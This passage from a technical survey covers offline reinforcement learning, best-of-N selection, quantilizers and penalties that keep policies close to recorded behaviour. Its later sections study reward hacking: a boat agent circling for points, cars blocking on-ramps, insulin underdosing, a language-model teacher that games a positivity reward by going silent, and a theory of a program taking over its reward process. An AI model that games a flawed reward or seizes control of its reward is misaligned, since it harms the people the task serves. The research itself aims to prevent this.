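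The choice of imitation model made a large difference. *EMaQ* uses an autoregressive model, which generates each part of the action in turn, based on the parts already generated. Replacing it with a variational autoencoder, as in BCQ, made results much worse, and they no longer improved steadily as N increased. Yet the two models performed almost equally well when they controlled the robot without a value function. A cloned policy can therefore perform well on its own and still be a poor source of candidates, because selecting candidates with the value function picks out the policy's rare mistakes.

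*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem with diffusion models, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. Simple networks produced outlier actions, which the value function sometimes rated highly. If 1% of samples are outliers with inflated values, picking the best of 32 will select one in about 28% of decisions. With these networks, scores fell as the number of candidates rose, especially in mazes. With a larger and better-regularised network, more candidates improved scores on the walking and running robots and made little difference in the mazes.

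IDQL takes its value function from implicit Q-learning, which trains using only recorded actions, so the program uses the cloned policy only when it acts. An engineer can therefore change N without retraining anything. On 15 D4RL data sets, IDQL scored a total of 1213.8, compared with 1070.4 for implicit Q-learning with its usual policy and 1209.7 for diffusion Q-learning, which uses the value function directly to train a diffusion policy. When the researchers let only one setting per method differ between types of task, IDQL scored 1150.9 and diffusion Q-learning scored 957.4.

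### Sampling several actions at once

Many recent methods use flow models, which turn random noise into an action by moving it a short distance at a time. During training, the network learns the direction from a random noise point to a recorded action, at points along the line between them. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) combined a flow model with best-of-N in a method called Q-chunking. The model proposes N sequences, or chunks, of h actions, and the value function rates each chunk as a whole. The robot carries out the best chunk before it chooses again. The learning target is

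target = the next h rewards, discounted, + γ^h · (highest Q among N chunks drawn h steps later)

According to *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026), action chunks are often crucial for real robots because they keep movements coherent over time and work better with data that shows several ways of doing a task. Chunks also avoid a bias that usually arises when a target includes several recorded rewards, which depend on later actions that the old policy took but the new policy might not. In Q-chunking, the value applies to the whole recorded sequence, including the actions that led to those rewards.

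Chunks also tighten the restriction on unusual behaviour. Suppose a manoeuvre needs five actions in a row, each with an independent cloned probability of 0.1. If the program chooses one action at a time from 32 candidates at each step, there is an 84% chance that all five actions will be available when needed. A chunk containing all five has a probability of one in 100,000, so it appears among 32 candidate chunks only about 0.03% of the time. Sampling chunks protects against long departures from the data, but it also makes it harder to build a good new sequence from individually familiar actions.

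Sampling 32 chunks at every decision takes computation, so another version of Q-chunking trains a policy to produce a good chunk directly. It builds on flow Q-learning (FQL), whose policy turns noise into an action in a single step. Training raises the estimated value of that action and penalises its squared distance from the action that the cloned policy produces from the same noise. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two versions with a new method, ACH, that uses one chunk per decision. Each table entry gives the score after offline training, then the score after further practice in the simulator.

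| Task | Trained policy (QC-FQL) | Best of 32 | ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 0 → 47 | 0 → 72 | 1 → 72 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 10 → 67 | 30 → 80 | 0 → 84 |
| Arranging four cubes | 1 → 33 | 8 → 42 | 0 → 52 |

Best-of-32 beat the trained policy in every environment, and ACH matched or beat best-of-32. All three methods scored low when they learned only from a fixed dataset. Most of the improvement came from practice in the environment, so the final scores are weak evidence about learning from fixed data.

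### Keeping the support without drawing candidates

FQL's distance penalty does not keep the policy within the support. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) prove in *ReFORM* that a policy can be arbitrarily close to the behaviour policy by this measure and still take unsupported actions. Moving a little probability just past the edge of the data adds almost nothing to the average distance, but the value estimates there may be badly wrong.

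In ReFORM, the cloned policy is a flow model trained to turn noise drawn uniformly from a ball into actions. A second flow model learns to choose noise that leads to high-value actions. If one of its steps would leave the ball, the algorithm removes the outward part of the step, so the noise stays inside and the final action is always one that the cloned policy could have produced. In a test with ordinary, unbounded noise in both models, the method learned nothing useful.

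Zhang and colleagues tested ReFORM on 40 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and object handling. Half the tasks used clean data from an expert policy, and half used noisy data from a very poor one. The table gives average returns, scaled for each task so that 0 is the lowest return of any method compared and 100 is the highest. IFQL is IDQL with a flow model. DSRL is an earlier method that also chooses the noise, but from a distribution with a single peak and within limits that an engineer sets for each environment.

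| Method | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| IFQL (best-of-N) | 28 | 39 |
| FQL, penalty tuned on clean data | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, a tenth of that penalty | 26 | 70 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |

The two rows for FQL show that the right penalty weight depends on the quality of the data. The weight that worked on expert data held the policy too close to bad behaviour on noisy data, while the weaker weight did better on noisy data and worse on expert data. ReFORM used the same settings throughout, but DSRL beat it by 82 to 71 on the clean navigation tasks and by 80 to 60 on moving two cubes with noisy data.

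ReFORM is a weaker safeguard than its proofs may suggest. It restricts actions to the cloned policy's support but sets no probability threshold, and Zhang and colleagues count its ability to use low-probability actions as an advantage. If E came from 1% of the ball, the noise generator could draw from that 1% every time, whereas best-of-32 would find E in 28% of decisions. ReFORM therefore behaves like best-of-N with an unlimited N, and it can still choose any unsupported action that the cloned policy produces by mistake.

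### Spreading the choice within the support

The same group addressed some of these problems in a later method. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, describe a small navigation task in which a policy limited to supported actions still gets stuck at a wall. Its choices cluster around a false peak in the value function. LASER therefore adds a reward for entropy, which means spreading the noise more evenly over the ball. For a fixed value function, the best noise distribution gives each point z a density proportional to

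exp(Q(s, z)/α)

where Q(s, z) is the value of the action that z produces and α is the weight on entropy.

With even noise, this is mathematically the same as keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour, although Zhang and colleagues present the two as separate. Even noise produces the cloned policy, so weighting each noise point by exp(Q/α) multiplies the cloned probability of the resulting action by the same factor, as long as each action comes from a single point. The final policy is therefore proportional to G(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α), which is the solution under a KL penalty with β = α. Training the cloned policy on uneven noise breaks this equivalence. Zhang and colleagues tried that on one task and got similar success rates, which weakly supports their view.

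Across 40 OGBench settings, LASER succeeded in 83% of episodes on average, compared with 72% for ReFORM, 67% for DSRL, 65% for QAM, 63% for FQL and 36% for IFQL with 32 candidates. QAM is a flow method with an explicit KL penalty, so in theory it aims at the same kind of policy as LASER. The gap of nearly 19 points between them must have another cause, such as the bounded noise or training details. One such detail is that LASER rescales the slopes of the value function to a standard average size, so α does not depend on the units of the reward. This may be why a single value of α worked on every task. The choice of α still matters. On one task with clean data, success was 50% at 1/α = 3, 89% at 10 and 30% at 30.

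IFQL's poor result is probably weaker evidence against best-of-N than it looks, because its value function is a more likely cause than its sampling. Zhang and colleagues blame the difficulty of searching by random draws when actions have many dimensions, but their own figures don't fit this explanation well. On moving one cube, IFQL succeeded 78% of the time with clean data, where it chose among chunks with 25 dimensions, and 19% of the time with noisy data, where it chose single actions with only five. IFQL uses implicit Q-learning, which undervalues states where good actions are rare. Q-chunking trains its values on the best of the sampled candidates, and it did well with the same N.

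LASER depends on the cloned policy in the same way as ReFORM. Its developers warn that staying within the support does not make a robot safe, because the data may contain unsafe actions and the cloned policy may make mistakes. They call for safety checks and monitoring before anyone uses such policies on physical systems.

### Lowering values where the cloned policy has low density

Flow models can also give each action a probability density, which makes something close to a mask possible again. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several imitation models on artificial data with four clusters. The variational autoencoder put a noticeable number of samples outside the clusters. A diffusion model with 50 steps sampled well but estimated density poorly. The flow model did both well.

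Their method, Flow Actor-Critic (FAC), uses the density to decide which estimates to lower. Each action gets the weight

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 − G(a|s)/ε)

so the weight is zero for actions with a density of at least ε and rises towards 1 as the density approaches zero. Training then lowers the values of the policy's actions in proportion to their weights. When values are stored in a table, one update gives

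Q(s, a) = target − (α/2) · w(s, a) · π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)

In the five-action example, let ε be 0.04 and α be 0.2, and suppose the current policy takes E 90% of the time. E's weight is 0.75, so its estimate falls by 0.1 × 0.75 × 90 = 6.75, from 12 to 5.25. The other four actions have probabilities above 0.04 and keep their estimates, so D becomes the best choice, as it does under a mask with τ = 0.1. CQL, by contrast, would also change the estimates of common actions.

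The value of ε determines which actions receive the deduction. For some tasks, Chae and colleagues set it to the lowest density of any recorded action in the data set. No recorded action then receives the deduction, however rare, so an action like E with two lucky records would keep its inflated estimate. For other tasks, they compare each of the policy's actions with the densities of recorded actions in the current training batch, which can be stricter.

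FAC also keeps FQL's distance penalty on the policy. On 50 OGBench tasks, FAC averaged 60.3, against 43.6 for FQL, 30.3 for IFQL and 22.9 for IDQL. One puzzle, on which FAC scored 100 and FQL 29.6, accounts for about two-fifths of its lead over FQL. On D4RL, FAC led in the mazes, with 90.5 against 83.5 for FQL, but an older method with a simpler policy did slightly better on the walking and running robots. The researchers tuned the strengths of both penalties, so FAC lacks ReFORM's advantage of fixed settings.

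In one experiment, they applied best-of-N to each trained policy, drawing 1, 10, 30 or 50 actions and taking the one with the highest estimated value. FQL performed much worse as the number of candidates grew, while FAC performed about the same. The extra candidates made FQL more likely to pick an action whose value was overestimated, whereas FAC had already lowered most of those estimates.

### Re-ranking the output of robot and language models

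Best-of-N can improve a model without changing it. V-GPS (value-guided policy steering), introduced in 2024, applies this to general-purpose robot policies trained by imitation. The policy proposes several actions, and a separately trained value function picks one. The method needs only the policy's samples, so one value function can be used with several policies. Sharing a value function this way weakens the original argument for restricting actions to those the cloned policy would take. In offline learning, the policy and the value function are trained on the same data, so the value function can usually estimate the value of the policy's likely actions. If they are trained on different data, the policy may often propose actions that are rare or absent in the value function's training data.

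Language models raise the same issue. The model writes N answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that more candidates can make the result worse when the scorer is imperfect. If ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error over the language model's own answers, there are cases in which best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at least

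(1 − e⁻³) · √(N · ε²/32), or about 0.17 · √N · ε

The proof uses a bad answer that the model gives with a probability of at least 3/N. Such an answer appears among N candidates more than 95% of the time, but it can be so rare that a large error in its score hardly affects the average error. With ε = 0.1 and N = 300, the scorer could overrate an answer of probability 1% by a full point and score every other answer correctly. A scorer that looks accurate on typical answers can therefore be badly wrong about the answer that best-of-N selects.

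More candidates also make it more likely that at least one is good. How much they help depends on coverage, which is how often the language model produces good answers. Suppose that 1% of its answers are good and ε is again 0.1. Going from 100 candidates to 400 cuts the chance that none is good from 37% to 2%, but it raises the worst-case shortfall from scoring errors from at least 0.17 to at least 0.34. Going to 1,600 doubles that shortfall again and removes only the remaining 2% chance. With better coverage, fewer candidates would be enough.

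The harm from a large N in practice depends on how the errors are distributed. If they were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 300 errors would be about 0.29 points, compared with 1 point in the worst case.

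## When the reward is wrong

The methods described so far assume that the reward measures what people want, and that the difficulty lies in estimating it from limited data. Researchers in AI safety often worry about a different failure, in which the program estimates the reward correctly but the reward omits something that matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left drivers on the ramps unable to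 move.

When the reward is wrong, a program may learn a trick such as stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp. More data would not prevent this, and a better value function would only help the program find such tricks more reliably. Imitation helps, separately from any effect on extrapolation error, because human drivers hardly ever stop like this, so records of their driving contain information about what people want that the reward leaves out. A program that has to stay close to recorded behaviour can't exploit a faulty reward as much.

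### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. It uses a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated value and keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer. It could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, but people hardly ever try this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to either.

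In the five-action example, the top tenth of the cloned policy's probability consists of all of E (0.01), all of D (0.07) and 0.02 of C's 0.12. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore takes E 10% of the time, D 70% and C 20%. At q = 1 it imitates the cloned policy, and as q approaches zero its behaviour approaches always taking the best action that the cloned policy supports.

To prove the bound, let h(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning harm that the reward omits, and let G be the base distribution. The quantilizer divides the base probability of each action it keeps by q, except that it keeps only part of an action on the boundary. Its own probability for an action, π(a), is therefore never more than G(a)/q. If no hidden cost is negative, multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

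expected hidden cost = Σ π(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ G(a) · h(a)

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. If it is 0.001 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.01. The bound holds whatever the hidden costs are, so nobody has to know them.

No other rule with the same guarantee can achieve a higher average estimated value. If a rule took some action a with probability above G(a)/q, a hidden cost that fell only on that action would break the guarantee. The quantilizer gets the highest estimated value possible under this cap by giving each action probability G(a)/q, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities sum to 1. Best-of-N with ten candidates has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but in the five-action example its average estimated value is 7.1, compared with 7.4 for the quantilizer.

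### The matching bound for a mask

Let a\* be the action that a masked program chooses in some state, and m the probability of the most likely action there. Because a\* passed the mask, G(a\*) > τm. The base distribution's expected hidden cost includes the term G(a\*) · h(a\*) and other terms that are not negative, so it is greater than τm · h(a\*) whenever a\* has a hidden cost. Rearranging gives

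hidden cost of the masked program < (1/(τm)) · hidden cost of the base distribution

For τ = 0.3 and m = 0.5, the factor is 6.7. Like the quantilizer's bound, this bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Both bounds limit the program's harm relative to the cloned policy, so they limit it relative to the recorded people only if the clone is accurate.

The mask's factor changes from state to state, whereas a quantilizer's is always 1/q. If a thousand actions are equally likely, m is 0.001 and the mask's factor is 3,333. With continuous actions, each action has probability zero, so a rule that picks a single action has no bound. Carey makes this point about programs that maximise a weighted sum of reward and closeness to the data, and it also applies to a mask that uses probability densities.

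The mask also has a lower estimated value than a quantilizer with the same worst-case bound. In the five-action example with τ = 0.3, the mask chooses B, whose cloned probability is 0.3, so the hidden harm can be at most 3.3 times that of the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 has the same bound and an average estimated value of 6.3, compared with 5 for B. The mask does better if the harm comes from a rare action. If E actually leads to an injury worth −50, the quantilizer still takes it 3.3% of the time and averages 4.2, while the mask never takes it and gets 5. A mask prevents harm that only rare actions cause, but it can choose a harmful common action every time.

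Both bounds can become useless over several decisions. A masked program takes each of its ten chosen actions with certainty, while the cloned policy might produce the same sequence with a probability of only 0.15¹⁰. If the harm depends on the whole sequence, the factor rises from 6.7 to 6.7¹⁰, or about 170 million. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the recorded traders did each half of the time. Any threshold below 1 permits both actions. If one pattern of 20 trades causes a disaster, the traders would produce it about once in a million attempts, but a masked program could produce it every time. The factor stays at 6.7 only if the harms from individual actions add up and the actions don't affect which states come next.

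Quantilizers have the same problem when they choose one action at a time, and MIRI lists repeated games among their weaknesses. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this problem. Suppose a program outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, its reward is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 1/8 for each number separately, both numbers are always above 0.875, which happens in only 1 of 64 draws from the base distribution on average. With q = 1/8 for the pair, the program picks at random from pairs with a sum of at least 1.5, and the factor stays at 8. A mask on whole plans is less practical because each plan has a tiny probability, so m would have to be tiny too.

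### When quantilizing helps

The bound limits the harm but does not guarantee a good result. Suppose 94.99% of base actions are ordinary and worth 1, 5% are skilled and worth 5, and 0.01% exploit a flaw in the reward. An exploit scores 10 but is really worth −90.

| q | Exploits | Skilled actions | Ordinary actions | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% | 94.99% | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 10% | 89.98% | 1.38 |
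| 0.05 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0 | 4.81 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 90% | 0 | −4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0 | 0 | −90 |

The quantilizer takes mostly mediocre actions if q is too large and mostly exploits if q is too small. An engineer can't work out the best q without knowing how common the exploits are. A different design that chooses among all actions scoring within 10% of the maximum would avoid mediocre actions but pick an exploit every time. If exploits are the only way to score well, no q does better than imitation. It may help to arrange the task so that many safe plans score near the maximum. For example, an engineer could ask a robot for one paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave steel and tools within reach.

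Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the hidden part of the reward. If hidden benefits can't exceed c, and the demonstrations have an average hidden loss of at most k, then

true performance ≥ average written reward under the quantilizer − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

With c = 0, this is Taylor's bound. With q = 0.1 and k = 0.001, the guarantee weakens by 0.01 when c is 0 and by a further 9 when c is 1. The further loss arises because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset hidden harms. If half of the recorded actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1, the demonstrations look harmless on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only the harmful half.

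Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited, so it suits tasks that could go much worse than expected but not much better. When hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either maximising the written reward or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. When neither is limited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three games, training each one to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest written reward. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the written reward was how far right it was. In Hopper, the one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the written reward was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the written reward was the game score, and the hidden loss depended on how long the ball was trapped between two bumpers.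 A program that maximised the written reward failed in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in every game. In Hopper, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also did much better than plain imitation, and the others did about as well as imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only Video Pinball met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would work best. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 learns from about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations in Hopper but only about four of the 380 in Video Pinball.

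### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

A cloned policy can be very accurate by the usual measure and still be a poor safeguard. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the clone takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the person from the clone, which training minimises, is only 0.01. A program that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a capable program could exploit this gap.

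Their theory concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, and more to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the person acts normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever maximises the reward. The records don't include the event, so they can't provide evidence against this hypothesis. Suppose the imitator gives it a weight of one in a thousand. The imitator then gives any later sequence of actions at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A program that acts as the hypothesis predicts therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many actions it takes.

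Cohen and colleagues prove that for any unprecedented event, some nearly reward-maximising policy has a small divergence of this kind. The limit on that divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the event. It doesn't depend on how safe the person's behaviour was, or directly on how much data the imitator has. With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep finding unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

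This is dangerous only if maximising the reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider a program that could get the highest possible reward forever by taking control of the process that sets it. They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, another common measure. This is because under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the cloned policy copies the trusted person perfectly.

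A mask would block some of these strategies, because it checks every action separately. But a program might get past the mask gradually if the clone bases its predictions on the history, as a language model does. Suppose the strange hypothesis has a weight of 0.001 and always predicts action X, while all the others give X a probability of 0.3 and another action 0.7. X passes the mask, since its probability is about 0.43 times the other action's. Each time the program takes X, the odds of the strange hypothesis rise by a factor of 3.3. After six times, the strange hypothesis has more than half the weight, and the mask then permits whatever that hypothesis predicts next.

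### A silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. The reward was another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. In early attempts with an ordinary KL penalty, the teacher either never learned a high-reward strategy or found one, after which the penalty no longer restrained it. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

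With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then did the same, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral also assigned high probability to silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared transcripts and rated the unmodified Mixtral above the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

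A quantilizer has a divergence of 10 nats when q is about 1/22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing. They infer that the trained teacher was further from real people than from Mixtral. They also made the conversations longer while keeping the total budget the same, which lowers the average divergence per token. The teacher was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

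The experiment supports the claim that a program can use a small budget to switch an imitation model to a simple, unrepresentative pattern. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple in general. The experiment was small, with three usable runs for each budget, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models. The theory also describes an ideal form of prediction that no real system can carry out. How much the problem matters for a given clone depends on how much probability it gives to actions the person would never take.

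### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one that sometimes leaves the choice of action to a person. It keeps the hypotheses that have enough weight compared with the better-supported ones, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives actions X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lowest values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.8, so the person chooses with the remaining probability of 0.2.

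If the hypothesis that correctly describes the person is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person, and can never do something the person would never do. Similarly, a quantilizer that takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the imitator takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the person. Keeping more hypotheses makes it more likely that the correct one is among them, but also leads to more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

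Nobody can yet run this imitator, because it has to consider every computable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a set of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because the models might all omit the same possibility. The proposal also needs a person to be available, so it suits a hospital better than a fast-moving car. A program that avoids everything a person might never do will also fail to achieve some things that a more capable program could.

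### Measuring the states that a policy reaches

A program can also do harm through actions that each look almost normal. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The written reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program learned to give slightly less than the base policy each time. The patients' glucose levels ended up far from those under the base policy and far outside the healthy range.

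A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the base policy leaves a dangerous state with a probability of 1% at each step, and so stays for 100 steps on average. A policy that leaves with a probability of 0.1% stays for 1,000 steps on average, although its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.007 nats per step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment in which a policy scores better than the base policy even after the penalty, but has a lower true reward. A mask can do even worse in the example above. At τ = 0.3 it forbids leaving altogether, because the base policy is 99 times more likely to stay than to leave.

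Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. Their measure is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

(new policy's frequency / base policy's frequency) − 1

If the new policy visits some combination 1,000 times as often as the base policy, that visit adds 999 to this average but only 6.9 to the KL divergence. The measure appears in a bound on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the written and the true reward over the base policy's visits. If the new policy visits only combinations that the base policy also visits, then

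true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (written gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. For a single decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² of at most 9. At ρ = 0.8, its written gain has to exceed 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to guarantee any true gain. If the written rewards are normally distributed, the top tenth averages only 1.75, just short of this. At ρ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.5.

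The researchers compared several penalties in simulations where maximising the written reward was known to fail. Besides traffic and glucose, the simulations included a pandemic, where the written reward left out the political cost of restrictions, and a tomato-watering robot that also earned reward for standing where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better.

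| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on actions prevented disaster in all four tasks but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The penalty on visited states and actions did better in all four, most clearly on glucose. For each method, the researchers report the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose the weight that way, although the χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of weights.

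Laidlaw and colleagues estimate visit frequencies by training a network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, which requires running both policies. They did not test whether offline methods would prevent the same failures. They also assume access to the base policy itself, so their method doesn't solve the problem of an imitation model that gives too much probability to things people never do. Measuring visits is equivalent to measuring actions for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, but not for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

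### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same assumption about correlation and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with it. With W for the written gain, their guarantee is

true gain ≥ ρ · W − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − W²)

For the quantilizer above, this raises the guaranteed gain at ρ = 0.9 from 0.50 to 0.52. At ρ = 0.8 there is still no guarantee of improvement. The two bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one does not identify any more policies as safe improvements, though it ranks them more accurately. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. Some advantage was to be expected because their method optimises worst-case return, but they also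 report higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations.

Their analysis supports banning anything the base policy never does. The correlation does not constrain the reward for combinations of state and action that the base policy never visits, so the worst possible reward there has no lower limit and no finite penalty can make up for it. For combinations that are only rare, the worst case is finite. The argument therefore justifies a support constraint but not a threshold of 0.3.

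Other recent work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the reward itself more conservative. In RLHF, a language model learns from a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Developers usually add a KL penalty because the reward model may overrate unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead retrains the reward model to avoid such overestimates. Language models trained on the corrected reward did better without the KL penalty than with it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle to best-of-N, with proofs for a simplified setting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much the language model can learn, and instead steers training towards policies for which the reward model is likely to be accurate.

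These methods suit a reward model that is accurate on familiar answers but unreliable on unusual ones. They offer less protection against a harm that the people who gave the feedback overlooked, because the reward model can be confident and wrong about it even in ordinary cases. Imitation may still help if the people being imitated avoided the harm without being asked to.

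## What the mask costs in better but unfamiliar actions

When the best action is rare in the records, every restriction described so far can reduce reward. How much is lost depends partly on how much a program can improve using only familiar actions. A mask checks each action separately, so it allows new sequences of familiar actions, and these can earn more reward than any sequence in the records.

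### New sequences of familiar actions

A maze has two entrances, west and south, whose paths meet at a crossing. From there, one path leads to the exit, which earns 1, and the other leads to a dead end. In the records, 100 people entered from the west and went to the dead end, and 100 entered from the south and found the exit, so nobody walked from the west entrance to the exit. A cloned policy that sees only its current position takes each path from the crossing half the time. Masked Q-learning learns from the southern walks that the path to the exit is worth more, passes that value back along the western path, and reaches the exit from either entrance. With ten such crossings in a row, the cloned policy would get through about once in 1,024 attempts, and masked Q-learning would get through every time.

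The threshold can prevent this. If only 20 people had entered from the south, the way to the exit would have a ratio of 0.2, and a mask with τ = 0.3 would forbid it.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, work out when learning from rewards beats imitation. They measure the data by C\*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contains it. C\* is 1 if the best policy produced the data. When no episode can earn more than 1, their bound on the loss from cloning includes the term

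(C\* − 1) · H/2

where H is the effective length of the task. More data doesn't shrink this term. At C\* = 1.1 and H = 10 it is 0.5, half of the largest possible return. In their bound for a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning, every term shrinks as the data grows.

If a perfect expert supplied the data and the program starts from the same situations, offline learning has no general advantage over cloning. The loss then comes from states missing from the data, where both methods' choices are guesses. Offline learning can do better, even with expert data, if the starting situations change or if few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions are good there, as in a narrow doorway. In a wide room, many directions will do, and a program that uses rewards can quickly learn a good one, while a clone is trained to reproduce the expert's exact mix of actions.

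Noisy data can be even better if it covers what the best policy would do. The loss bound then grows with √H for offline learning, and with H for cloning the same amount of expert data. Failed attempts also help if they contain useful segments, as in the maze. Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on a simulated robot arm, with these success rates in per cent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
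|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and grasping | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Closing, opening and grasping | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Picking, placing, opening and grasping | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Without careful tuning, CQL's results on expert data were close to those of cloning or worse, so poor tuning may explain some of the contrary results on human demonstrations. CQL isn't a mask, but in small grid mazes, a method that constrained the policy directly also did much better than cloning when the starting positions changed. A mask should suit noisy expert data particularly well because it blocks the expert's slips, which are rare in the states where they happen, and still allows the recoveries, which are common in the states that the slips lead to.

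Recombining familiar actions has limits. BCQ only matched its demonstrator on most Atari games, and SPIBB was too cautious when its baseline was poor. Uneven data can also make the good action rare in the situations where the program most needs it.

### AlphaGo's move 37

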